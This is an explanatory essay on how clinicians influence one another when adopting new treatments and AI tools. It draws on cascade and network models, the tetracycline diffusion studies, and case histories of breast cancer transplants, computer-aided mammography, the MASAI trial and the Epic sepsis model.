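Dramatic successes cause a different distortion. *Social Transmission Bias and Investor Behavior* (Han, Hirshleifer and Walden, 2018) models investors who are more likely to win others over to their strategy after high returns, and especially after very high ones. Risky strategies spread in this model because their occasional big wins attract many converts. Similarly, an AI assistant that once caught a collapsed lung might win more admirers than one that makes slightly fewer errors every day.

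### Would it help to talk less?

If talk spreads errors as well as evidence, a less connected community might sometimes do better. The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued this in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007). He simulated researchers who choose between an established method and a new one. They know how well the established method works but are unsure about the new one. Each researcher uses the method she currently thinks is better, shares her results with her neighbours, and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

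When everyone could see everyone else's results, the group agreed quickly but was more likely to settle on the worse method. Groups arranged in a ring, in which each researcher saw only two neighbours' results, were slower but more reliable. The difference comes from early bad luck. If the new method is better but does poorly in its first few trials, a fully connected group hears about this at once and may abandon it. Nobody collects the results that would have restored its reputation. In a ring, the poor results spread slowly, so some researchers keep using the method long enough to discover that it works.

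Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They ran the model with a wider range of settings and found that less communication helped only when the problem was especially hard, meaning that the group was small, each researcher collected little data at a time, and the two methods were nearly equally good. Otherwise, well-connected groups were about as reliable as less connected ones and reached agreement sooner.

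One department comparing two similar assistants on a handful of cases might meet those conditions, but a profession with thousands of users who share their results probably would not. Zollman's simulated researchers also go wrong by abandoning a good method too soon. If they adopt a bad one, they keep collecting results about it and can discover their mistake. The model therefore gives little reason to limit discussion of failures in an AI system that is already widely used.

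Real research communities provide some evidence that separate investigation matters. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes a study of biomedical claims about how drugs affect genes. When a few scientists had collaborated on several papers supporting a claim, they tended to cite the same literature and use the same methods, and their claims were much less likely to replicate. The study was observational, so these communities may have differed in other ways. Its results are clearer evidence for testing a tool in different ways than for talking to colleagues less.

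### When people say what is safe

So far, we have assumed that everyone is trying to find the better tool and says what they think. But people may also act or speak to protect their own standing.

The economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled one form of herding in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). Their model might apply to two hospital department heads who decide in turn whether to buy an AI assistant. An able head receives useful evidence, while a less able one receives noise. Neither knows whether she is able, but both want the hospital's board to think so. Able heads tend to receive the same evidence, so the board takes agreement between the two as a sign of ability.

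Suppose the first head buys the assistant but the second has evidence against it. If the second declines, the disagreement suggests that at least one of them is a poor judge, and it may be her. If she buys it and it fails, the board may conclude that two able people were unlucky in the same way. So she buys it despite her evidence. This argument depends on able people tending to make the same mistakes, because failing together would be no excuse if their errors were independent.

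The second head can sincerely want a good assistant and still make this choice. In Kuran and Sunstein's reputational cascades, people more directly mislead others by voicing opinions they don't hold. A listener who knows this happens should discount what she hears, and she can use Bayes' rule to work out by how much. Suppose a trial gives the correct result 70% of the time, whether the assistant is good or bad. Clinicians whose trial went well always praise the assistant, and 80% of those whose trial went badly praise it too. If the assistant is good, a clinician praises it with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. If it is bad, the probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. Hearing praise therefore multiplies the odds that the assistant is good by only 0.94/0.86, or about 1.09.

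After hearing three clinicians praise an AI system, a listener who started at even odds should put the chance that the system is good at 57%. If she takes their praise at face value, she will put that chance at 93%.

Criticism is as informative as it would be if everyone were honest, because only clinicians who had a bad trial ever criticise the assistant. One critic still divides the odds by 7/3, and it would take praise from ten people to outweigh that. A department where people are afraid to speak therefore has good reason to listen closely to its few critics, although it may be the least likely to do so.

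Who talks to whom also affects how honestly people share their opinions. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) discusses an earlier model by Mohseni and Williams in which people share opinions and also want to conform. In that model, stated opinions were particularly uninformative when everyone was linked to one central person. People were more likely to say what they really thought in a ring, where each had few contacts. A popular champion of an AI system can thus have too much influence and also make others less candid.

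### Telling honest learning from self-protection

Learning and concern for one's standing can produce the same behaviour, and they often occur together. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2008), in *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets*, point out that someone who wants to be known for good decisions may rely on earlier decision-makers because those people have useful information. A junior doctor who follows a senior one may be learning, protecting her reputation or both. To tell the motives apart, researchers would need to change something that affects only one of them.

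| What researchers could do | If clinicians are learning from colleagues | If clinicians are protecting their standing |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for opinions anonymously | They give the same opinions as in public | They are less favourable than in public |
| Keep each clinician's choice secret | Adoption changes little | Adoption falls |
| Reveal that the early users hardly tested the assistant | Adoption falls | Adoption changes little while senior staff still support it |
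| Publish a modest but unfavourable test | Some newcomers decline | Newcomers still adopt |

The last test follows from Bikhchandani and colleagues' argument that cascades are fragile, whereas penalties for dissent make behaviour stable. The test is less decisive than that argument suggests, because cascades often survived contrary evidence in the laboratory experiment by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, even though participants had no careers to protect. If a department keeps praising an assistant after it does badly in an evaluation, its members may be afraid to object, or they may have too much confidence in one another.

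A cleaner comparison would vary only whether clinicians' choices are private. A hospital could show two randomly chosen groups of clinicians the same colleagues' choices and reports, then let one group decide in private and make the other group's choices public. If more clinicians adopted the assistant in the public group, concern for their standing would be the likely reason.

People who choose privately can still double count, because they can sincerely mistake one trial for three. To detect this, researchers could give two groups of clinicians the same three recommendations and tell only one group that all three came from the same trial. If the groups were equally confident, either the uninformed group had already guessed the common source or the informed group had failed to allow for it. Asking both groups how many separate trials they thought they had heard about would show which explanation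 was right.

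## Do physicians adopt new treatments because their colleagues do?

Doctors do influence one another's prescribing, but the effect is often modest and hard to separate from the effect of marketing. Much of the debate concerns a single set of records from the 1950s, which the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel collected to study how a new antibiotic, tetracycline, spread among doctors in four Illinois cities. Their book *Medical Innovation* (1966) became the classic evidence that new treatments spread through professional ties, but later researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions from the same data.

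### The tetracycline study

The drug company Lederle launched the first tetracycline product in November 1953. Coleman, Katz and Menzel's team interviewed 126 of the 148 general practitioners, internists and paediatricians in Peoria, Bloomington, Quincy and Galesburg. To avoid relying on doctors' memories of when they first used the drug, the team also checked three days of prescriptions at local pharmacies about once a month for 16 months. This gave them usable records for 125 doctors, including a few listed as specialists who were really in general practice. By the end, 109 of the 125 (87%) had prescribed tetracycline.

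To map professional ties, the interviewers asked each doctor where they turned for advice about treatment and which three or four colleagues they most often discussed cases with. They also interviewed 98 other doctors, chosen to represent the kinds of colleagues the main group named most often.

Doctors who advised each other or discussed cases tended to start prescribing tetracycline at about the same time. Coleman, Katz and Menzel concluded that these conversations helped the drug spread, especially among well-connected doctors and in the early months. In their account, doctors look to colleagues when judging an unfamiliar drug, and those who talk regularly come to share a view.

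### Friends or rivals?

The sociologist Ronald Burt tested this account in *Social Contagion and Innovation* (1987), using data he recovered from water-damaged punch cards. He pointed out that a drug that spreads only by copying should spread slowly at first, because there is hardly anyone to copy. Let *y* be the share of doctors who have adopted it and *k* a constant. If doctors only copy, *y* grows at the rate *ky*(1 − *y*), which is close to zero at the start. If they decide independently, it grows at the rate *k*(1 − *y*), which is fastest at the start. About 9% of the doctors adopted tetracycline in the first month, and it kept spreading quickly, without the slow start that copying alone would produce.

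Burt also fitted a model that allows for both processes, with a growth rate of (*p* + *qy*)(1 − *y*). He estimated *p* at 0.081 and *q* at 0.207. A doctor who hadn't yet adopted the drug therefore had about an 8% chance of doing so in a month when nobody else used it, and about an 18% chance once half the others did. The increase could reflect substantial copying, but *q* only measures how much faster doctors adopted as the number of users grew, and other influences may have been growing at the same time.

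Burt used the interviews to check whether doctors followed the particular colleagues they talked to, and found that they mostly didn't. When a doctor's advisers and discussion partners adopted tetracycline hardly predicted when the doctor did, with a standardised coefficient of 0.07, where zero means no relationship. Doctors who had not adopted it by the end had advisers and discussion partners who took it up about as quickly as the earliest adopters' advisers and discussion partners did.

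Burt found a closer match, with a coefficient of 0.32, between doctors who held similar positions in the network. Two doctors are in similar positions if they have ties to the same people, whether or not they talk to each other. For every month that a doctor's counterparts delayed, the doctor delayed by a little over half a month. Burt attributed this to rivalry, since a doctor whose colleagues could easily turn to someone else for advice wouldn't want to be the last to use a new drug. If he was right, the doctors were protecting their standing more than learning from conversation. But doctors in similar positions may also have had similar patients or heard from the same salespeople, which could also explain the match.

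### What happened when researchers added advertising

Lederle promoted tetracycline heavily, and neither the original study nor Burt's took this into account. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) reconstructed the campaign. In the first year, Lederle budgeted for 105 mailings to every physician in the United States, or about two a week. It also placed advertisements in most medical journals and sent salespeople to visit doctors. One salesperson recalled, "We swamped them with Achromycin", Lederle's brand name for the drug.

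Few doctors first learned about tetracycline from colleagues. When Coleman, Katz and Menzel's interviewers asked what had originally influenced them, 57% credited salespeople and 7% credited colleagues. Colleagues mattered more later. They were the most common final source of information before a doctor adopted the drug, at 28%, compared with 5% for salespeople.

Tetracycline was also easy to judge. It closely resembled antibiotics that doctors already used, and they could usually see within days whether a patient was improving. It also had fewer side effects than its rivals, which mattered a great deal at the time. In 1952, after warnings about its side effects, the competing antibiotic chloramphenicol had fallen from 38% to 5% of the market in four months.

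Van den Bulte and Lilien then reanalysed the data for 121 of the doctors. For each month, they estimated how a doctor's chance of adopting the drug depended on the share of relevant colleagues who already had. They measured this exposure in four ways, two based on direct ties and two on similar positions. Without advertising in the model, exposure appeared to matter on all four measures, and the odds of adopting were two to three times as high for doctors with the most exposure as for those with none. When they added the number of advertising pages that Lederle and its competitors had bought in three medical magazines, none of the four exposure effects remained statistically significant, and two became negative.

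This doesn't prove that advertising caused the doctors to adopt the drug. The advertising figures varied by month but were the same for every doctor, and they rose together with the number of users, so the effects of the two are hard to separate in a model. Van den Bulte and Lilien also acknowledge that their method could miss a real but weaker influence from colleagues if advertising made doctors aware of the drug and colleagues then persuaded them to use it.

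A multilevel reanalysis from 2010 disputes their result for a related reason. It grouped the doctors by city and month and gave each group its own baseline rate of adoption. The baseline is meant to account for everything the doctors in a city shared that month, including the advertising they saw and the number of local users. In this analysis, the apparent effect of advertising was misleading, and doctors' networks did contribute to their decisions.

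The results differ depending on how completely each model controls for conditions the doctors shared. The 2010 analysis used random intercepts, which assume that a group's shared conditions are unrelated to its members' exposure to colleagues already using the drug. That assumption is doubtful here because exposure grew month by month, as did Lederle's advertising. In 1990, Peter Marsden and Joel Podolny had used a stricter method that in effect compared doctors only with others in the same month. They found that doctors whose contacts used tetracycline were not significantly more likely to adopt it. The data on these 125 doctors probably can't settle whether tetracycline spread through conversation, but they no longer provide strong evidence that it did.

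### Why influence is so hard to measure

The sociologist Max Weber observed that people in the street all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain, but not because they are copying one another. Doctors in the tetracycline study may similarly have been responding to Lederle's advertising rather than to their colleagues. An unusually bad winter for infections, a new guideline or a change in price could also lead many doctors to adopt a drug at around the same time. Even the S-shaped adoption curve that researchers often take as a sign of contagion can arise without it. If a drug's price falls steadily, and most doctors would start using it at around the same middling price, adoption will be slow at first, then fast, then slow again.

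Friendship creates a different problem, because people tend to befriend others who resemble them. Suppose half of all doctors are enthusiasts for new technology, who have an 80% chance of adopting an AI assistant, and half are sceptics, who have a 20% chance. Everyone has one close friend of the same type, and nobody influences anybody. If a doctor's friend has adopted the assistant, there is an 80% chance that both are enthusiasts, so the doctor's own chance of adopting it is

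0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

If the friend hasn't adopted the assistant, the doctor's chance of using it is only 32%. A researcher who doesn't know which doctors are enthusiasts would see that doctors whose friends use the assistant are twice as likely to use it themselves, and might well call this contagion.

Knowing which of two colleagues adopted a treatment first doesn't show that one influenced the other, since two doctors who are both keen on new treatments will usually adopt it at different times anyway. The statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed in 2011 that this is a general problem. If people choose their friends partly for traits that also affect their behaviour, and researchers can't observe those traits, then data on who knows whom and who did what can't normally separate influence from similarity. To separate them, researchers need either an experiment or strong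 assumptions about how people form ties.

Estimates of influence can therefore shrink a lot when researchers allow for other explanations. *Professional networks and the diffusion of clinical guidelines in opioid prescribing* (Weng and Lee, 2026) analysed about two million annual records of US physicians' prescriptions from 2013 to 2020. Weng and Lee treated physicians who practised in the same ZIP code as peers and measured the average strength of their opioid prescriptions.

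| What Weng and Lee allowed for | Increase in a physician's prescribing the next year if peers prescribe 10% more |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 8.8% |
| The physician's own recent prescribing and number of patients | 2.0% |
| Also any lasting differences between physicians | 0.8% |
| Also anything affecting the whole county that year | 0.6% |

The controls removed more than nine tenths of the original association. What remains may not all be influence, because many physicians in the same ZIP code may never have met, and they may share a clinic policy or a group of patients that the rest of the county doesn't. But the controls could also hide some influence, because Weng and Lee's method would count habits a physician picked up from colleagues years ago as a lasting difference between physicians. Their final estimate is best read as a small but real short-term association between neighbours.

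### Evidence from studies with better controls

A later study, *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente, 2011), avoided two weaknesses of the tetracycline data. It followed 185 doctors in San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York for 17 months after the launch of an antiviral drug. The manufacturer gave the researchers its records of monthly sales calls to each doctor, so they could compare doctors exposed to different amounts of marketing. They also allowed every month to have its own baseline rate of adoption, which removes any trend that all the doctors shared.

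This drug was also much harder to judge than tetracycline. It treated a chronic infection that could be fatal, and doctors couldn't quickly tell whether it was working. Only 65 of the 185 had prescribed it by the end. If doctors rely on each other mainly when they are unsure, colleagues' influence should be easier to find with this drug.

Iyengar and his coauthors asked the doctors to name colleagues with whom they discussed the disease or to whom they referred patients. Neither the number of those colleagues who had adopted the drug nor the number who had prescribed it in the previous month made a detectable difference to whether a doctor adopted it. The amount they prescribed did matter. Each additional prescription they had written in the previous month increased the doctor's odds of adopting the drug by roughly 1%. For comparison, one sales call increased those odds by about 45%.

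This pattern doesn't look like the simple cascade in which clinicians count earlier adopters. In that case, a colleague who tried the drug once would have had as much influence as one who prescribed it every week. Iyengar and colleagues think heavy users were more persuasive because they had more experience with the drug. That would be a sensible reason to follow them, although a doctor who prescribes a drug often has many chances to see how it performs but may not record the results. The study also can't rule out that doctors named colleagues who resembled them in ways the researchers didn't measure.

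*The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* (Manchanda, Xie and Youn, 2008) found a larger role for contagion, but defined colleagues more loosely, as physicians who practised nearby. Both marketing and adoption by these colleagues made a physician more likely to adopt a new drug launched in Manhattan. Marketing had the larger effect at first, but contagion had the larger effect from the fourth month, and by the seventeenth it accounted for about 90% of their combined effect.

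They also estimated a "social multiplier" of about 11%, meaning that if marketing directly persuaded 100 physicians to adopt the drug, those physicians would influence about 11 more to adopt it. The multiplier is much smaller than the 90% because it counts only the extra adoptions that marketing sets off, whereas physicians who adopted for other reasons could also influence their neighbours. The contagion persisted when Manchanda and his coauthors tested whether individual salespeople, local market conditions and several other factors could explain it. However, they inferred influence from distance, without knowing which physicians talked to one another.

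In a 2018 study of 21 new cancer drugs, the economists Leila Agha and David Molitor examined whether doctors adopted a drug sooner if the lead investigator of its main clinical trial worked in their region. Some regions are quicker to use any new drug, but because the lead investigators for different drugs worked in different places, Agha and Molitor could check whether a region was especially quick to use the drug its own investigator had tested. Patients in the investigator's region were initially 36% more likely to receive the drug than patients elsewhere, but other regions caught up within four years.

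The investigators knew more about these drugs than almost anyone else, so following them was a good way to learn. The benefit was also temporary, presumably because doctors elsewhere could read the trial results and gain experience with the drugs. An early lead in adopting an AI system might similarly fade if everyone had access to evaluations. If the only evidence were the early users' enthusiasm, others would be less likely to notice if it was misplaced.

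When US cardiologists moved to a region with different habits, their own practice immediately shifted by about two thirds of the difference between the two regions, and then changed no further. This effect is much larger than the others, but it is a rough estimate of the total influence of a doctor's surroundings. Colleagues are only part of that, because a cardiologist who changes hospitals also gets different equipment, rules and patients.

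### Who influences whom, and who pays them

Some doctors have more influence than others, but doctors don't always judge their own influence accurately. Iyengar and his coauthors counted how often colleagues named each doctor and asked the doctors to rate their own influence. The two measures were only weakly correlated (0.32). Doctors named by more colleagues adopted the antiviral drug earlier and were as responsive to colleagues' prescribing as other doctors were. Doctors who considered themselves influential were less responsive. Burke, Fournier and Prasad (2007) also found that physicians' "technological status" affected how much they influenced their colleagues' choice of medical technology.

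A company can take advantage of this. Iyengar and his coauthors used their model to compare two ways of promoting the antiviral drug. In the first, the company persuades the most frequently named doctor in each of the three cities to adopt the drug in the first month and to recommend it more strongly, which they modeled as ten extra prescriptions a month. In the second, it makes one extra sales call to each of the 185 doctors. Recruiting the three leading doctors produced more adoptions after eight months in one version of the model and after twelve in another.

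Drug companies appear to recognize that physicians influence their colleagues' prescribing. In *Drug Diffusion through Peer Networks*, Agha and Zeltzer (2018) matched payments from drug companies with prescriptions for new anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots. They found that the payments went disproportionately to physicians who shared patients with many colleagues and so had more opportunity to influence those colleagues.

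This makes it even harder to separate marketing from peer influence, because marketing may work through peers. Suppose a company pays a respected specialist to speak about an AI assistant, and six colleagues adopt it on her advice. A study of professional networks would correctly detect contagion, because the colleagues are responding to someone they know and trust, but the contagion began with the company's payment. If the six don't know about the payment, they may give her opinion more weight than it deserves.

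### Do colleagues affect whether doctors use AI?

Recent research suggests that colleagues also matter when physicians consider using AI, although surveys of intentions are weaker evidence than prescription records. In *Barriers, Facilitators, and Intention to Use AI for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), Austrian physicians who thought their colleagues valued AI had more positive attitudes towards it and stronger intentions to use it. Those colleagues may have influenced them, or the physicians may have assumed that others shared their own enthusiasm. *Medical Practitioners’ Acceptance and Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), a study of doctors in western China, notes that earlier studies disagree about whether social influence affects physicians' adoption of health technology.

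Colleagues can also discourage the use of AI. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 276 clinicians each read one of three descriptions of a physician and rated the physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7. A physician who didn't use generative AI scored 5.93 on average, compared with 4.99 for one who used it to verify decisions and 3.79 for one who relied on it as the main tool for making decisions. Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, differences between the clinicians can't easily explain this result.

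The experiment measured opinions of an imaginary physician, not adoption. But if doctors expect colleagues to think less of them for using AI, some may avoid it or use it without telling anyone. Colleagues of those who use it secretly would hear little about how many people use a tool, and perhaps even less about its mistakes, since reporting a mistake would mean admitting to having used the tool.

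Doctors' own experience can limit their colleagues' influence. The Singapore doctors whom Kuang and colleagues interviewed said that good reports from peers helped them trust the X-ray system, but whether they kept using it seemed to depend more on how accurate and useful they found it. They gained confidence when its output agreed with their own reading or with the radiologist's report. They could make the second comparison because the clinic still sent every X-ray to a radiologist. A doctor who asks an AI assistant a clinical question usually gets no later report to check the answer against.

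### What adoption figures leave out

The drug studies suggest that colleagues have the most influence when a treatment is risky and its results are hard to see. That describes the antiviral drug better than tetracycline. Like tetracycline, an AI assistant is easy to try, and a doctor can do so in a minute. But as with the antiviral drug, its results can be hard to judge, because a doctor may not notice when a fluent answer is wrong. Colleagues could therefore matter more for trust in an AI assistant than they did for tetracycline, though nobody can estimate the size of the effect from a study of prescriptions.

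These studies also measure whether doctors adopted a treatment, not whether they were right to, so an estimate of contagion could be the same for an excellent drug and a useless one. They don't show that anyone ignored their own evidence, as people do in an information cascade, because prescription records don't include what a doctor concluded from trying a drug.

Even a good drug can spread to patients who don't need it. Van den Bulte and Lilien mention a study in which researchers watched each of 88 general practitioners in North Carolina for several days, at about the time of tetracycline's launch. Two thirds of these doctors gave antibiotics to every patient with a respiratory infection without trying to find out whether the infection was bacterial or viral, although antibiotics don't work against viruses. In the Illinois pharmacy records, a doctor who prescribed tetracycline for a common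 cold would have counted as an adopter, just like one who prescribed it for bacterial pneumonia.

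## When has medicine adopted something widely before tests showed it did not work?

Sometimes a treatment or tool becomes routine before tests show whether it works. This happened with a breast cancer treatment in the 1990s, and later with two computer tools, one that marks possible cancers on breast X-rays and one that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nobody measured how much clinicians influenced one another in these cases, so the evidence on that point is indirect. It is mainly about who decided to adopt each one and what had changed when its use rose quickly.

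### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

Higher doses of chemotherapy may kill more cancer cells, but very high doses also destroy the bone marrow, which makes blood cells. From the late 1970s, some oncologists tried to get around this limit in women with breast cancer by removing and storing a patient's blood-forming stem cells before treatment. They then gave her enough chemotherapy to destroy her marrow and returned the stem cells so the marrow could grow back. Doctors were already using marrow transplants successfully against blood cancers, but Testing Treatments' *Bone marrow transplantation* explains that the transplants worked for those patients because the cancer was in the marrow itself.

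High-dose chemotherapy with a bone marrow transplant became a common treatment for breast cancer around 1990. Some 30,000 women had it before trials showed that it had no benefit, according to Oncology NEWS International's *The breast cancer HDCT/transplant debacle*. Early studies had reported that tumours responded, and many women and their doctors hoped for long-term survival. But Richard Rettig, who co-wrote the book *False Hope* about the episode, told the magazine that these studies were small, took place at single hospitals and seldom had adequate controls.

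Without a control group, doctors can easily credit a treatment with an effect that came from how the patients were selected. In one later US trial, 553 women whose cancer had spread to other organs first received standard chemotherapy, and only those whose disease responded could go on to a transplant. Women who responded would probably have lived longer than average anyway, so an oncologist who compared them with all other patients would have seen better survival even if the transplant did nothing.

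Comparisons with past patients can mislead too. In 1993, the oncologist William Peters and his colleagues reported that women with less advanced cancer did better after a transplant than earlier patients had on other treatments. Six years later, Peters's randomized trial of 783 women found no difference in survival between transplants and intermediate doses of the same drugs.

Insurers were sceptical from the start. The Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, a US federation of health insurers, sponsored several evaluations, which found the evidence too weak to recommend the procedure. Many insurers refused to pay for it. Newspapers ran stories of desperate women denied treatment to save money, patients sued, and 11 states eventually required insurers to cover it.

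Then, in 1995, the South African oncologist Werner Bezwoda published a randomized trial in which he reported, using data he had made up, that women who had transplants lived longer. Howard, Kenline and colleagues (2010), in *Is comparative effectiveness research effective?*, say that this trial and falling death rates from the procedure helped win over patients and physicians.

The treatment's popularity also delayed the trials that could have exposed the mistake. Women could get a transplant without joining a trial, and many didn't want to risk being randomly assigned to standard care. Rettig asked why they would take that risk when oncologists were telling them "this is your best hope". Howard and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of the women who had transplants in the 1990s were in a randomized trial. The US National Cancer Institute sponsored five high-priority trials, and one closed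 without results because too few women enrolled.

In April 1999, the American Society of Clinical Oncology released summaries of five trials. *Interim Results of Large Trials of High-Dose Chemotherapy* reports that four found no statistically significant difference in survival. The fifth, also by Bezwoda, appeared to show a benefit, but an investigation later found that he had fabricated this trial too.

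More results followed in 2000. The trial of women whose cancer had spread randomized 199 of them after they responded to standard chemotherapy. The National Cancer Institute's *High-Dose Chemotherapy for Breast Cancer* (2001) reports three-year survival of 32% with a transplant and 38% without, which was not a significant difference. Infections, vomiting and other side effects were much more common with the transplant. Another trial found three-year survival of 58% with a transplant and 77% without, but its 78 patients were too few to detect even a moderate difference reliably.

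### How quickly doctors gave it up

By May 2000, a year after researchers presented the trials at the society's annual meeting, the number of transplants had fallen to less than 20% of its peak. Howard and colleagues compared this fall with what earlier studies had found after unfavourable evidence about other treatments.

| Treatment | Use after the unfavourable evidence, as a share of its earlier level |
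|---|---|
| Transplants for breast cancer | Under 20% after one year |
| Calcium channel blockers after a heart attack | About 25% after three years |
| Pressure-assisted breathing for chronic lung disease | About 50% after three years |
| Hormone replacement therapy | 62% after two years |
| Doxazosin for high blood pressure | 78% after three years |

The rapid fall fits the theory that public evidence easily overturns a cascade, but there are other explanations. In the theory, a modest test would be enough, and several randomized trials are much stronger evidence than that. Transplants were also so gruelling that patients had good reason to refuse one if it didn't help them live longer. And the correction was quick only after the trial results came out, when the procedure had already been widely used for about a decade.

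Most hospitals seem to have stopped doing the transplants because patients and the doctors who referred them lost interest, rather than through a deliberate decision. Howard and colleagues found that the average hospital's caseload fell from 1.6 transplants a month to about 0.6 over the two years before it gave up the procedure. If hospitals had been making the decision, the numbers should have stayed steady and then dropped suddenly.

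The hospitals that had taken part in the trials were slower to stop. Half of them were still performing transplants 21 months after January 1999, while for all 122 hospitals in the analysis, half were still performing them after 15 months. Some may have been finishing other trials, but Howard and colleagues also suggest that physicians whose careers depended on this research may have influenced the decision.

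It is hard to say how much of the spread was due to peer influence. Rettig thought oncologists had legitimized the treatment long before anyone examined it thoroughly, and that these early decisions shaped events for years. In his account, press coverage, lawsuits, commercial interests and state laws then widened its use. This resembles a cascade, but many oncologists could have made the same mistake independently, based on their own evidence. They had read the same uncontrolled studies and may have seen the same kinds of carefully chosen patients.

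The laws seem to have done little to keep the treatment in use. Hospitals in the 11 states that required coverage stopped offering it at about the same rate as hospitals elsewhere. This is weaker evidence about how much the laws helped it spread.

### Computer-aided mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is an early form of AI that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The radiologist decides which areas need a closer look. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD in 1998, after promising laboratory studies in which it marked cancers on selected mammograms. Supporters hoped it would catch cancers a tired or hurried radiologist might miss.

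In 2001, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) for less than 5% of US screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). In 2002, Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans, increased its payment for CAD. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

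This timing points to payment as a major cause. If favourable reports from colleagues had been enough, use should have grown faster in the three years after approval. But payment was probably not the only cause, because clinics were also switching from film to digital mammography, which made CAD easier to use. Colleagues may also have helped to spread CAD once the money was available, but we can't tell from adoption figures.

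Evidence from ordinary practice soon cast doubt on the tool. Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 facilities in three states introduced CAD. At those seven, the share of healthy women correctly given the all-clear fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The number of cancers found hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so these results, published in 2007, could not rule out that it caught a few more tumours. A larger study of 1.6 million mammograms, summarized in NEJM Clinician, again found more false alarms with CAD and no increase in the share of cancers detected.

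Lehman and colleagues then analysed 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists. By then, users had more experience and the technology had improved.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Healthy women correctly given the all-clear | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD detected 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. This may be because they paid less attention to areas the software hadn't marked. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. The study was also observational, so radiologists might have used CAD more often for difficult cases.

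The laboratory studies had measured how well the software marked cancers, not whether it helped patients. Software can mark most cancers on a test set and still not help if radiologists would have seen those cancers anyway, or if they overlook the useful marks among the false ones. Lehman and colleagues calculated that, even on the most optimistic estimate, CAD would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it.

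The unfavourable evidence did not reverse adoption. In the clinics that Lehman and colleagues followed, the share of screening mammograms that were digital and read with CAD rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012, five years after the first large study found no clear benefit. In 2015, CAD still cost US patients and insurers more than $400 million a year. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Joshua Fenton, who had led the earlier studies, called on Congress to end that coverage. Clinics were paid extra each time they used CAD, and patients, unlike women considering a transplant, had little reason to refuse it.

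### When testing supported the tool

More recent AI has done much better in breast screening. The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) randomly assigned women in a public screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists read the images.

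The first of three analyses planned in advance, a safety check on 80,033 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the result mainly showed that using AI had not reduced detection. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) describes the later results. AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0), with 44% less reading work for radiologists and no significant increase in false alarms. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't always a benefit. The latest analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. There were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI. The trial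 was designed to test whether AI was no worse on this measure, and the reduction was too small to establish that it was better. Sensitivity did improve significantly, by 6.7 percentage points, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

A radiologist who trusted AI screening on a colleague's recommendation would have been right in this case. But the recommendation might have sounded much like earlier praise for CAD. The two tools differed in how they performed when researchers compared screening with and without them.

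Even good trial results apply to a particular version of a system and a particular way of working. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of the AI system Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) reports that, in Norwegian data, the newer version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Version 2.1 was no better at flagging the mammograms of women who later developed interval cancers. MASAI also compared AI with two human readers, so its results don't directly show how much AI would help a radiologist who normally works alone.

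### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems makes the electronic record software that many US hospitals use. In 2018, it released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the risk is high. An automatic warning was attractive because treatment works best when it starts early and federal agencies judge hospitals partly on their sepsis care. Hundreds of hospitals introduced the model.

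Epic's information sheet reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 76% to 83% for the model. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so guessing would achieve 50%. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of only 63% (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

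Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one case. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, the group for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

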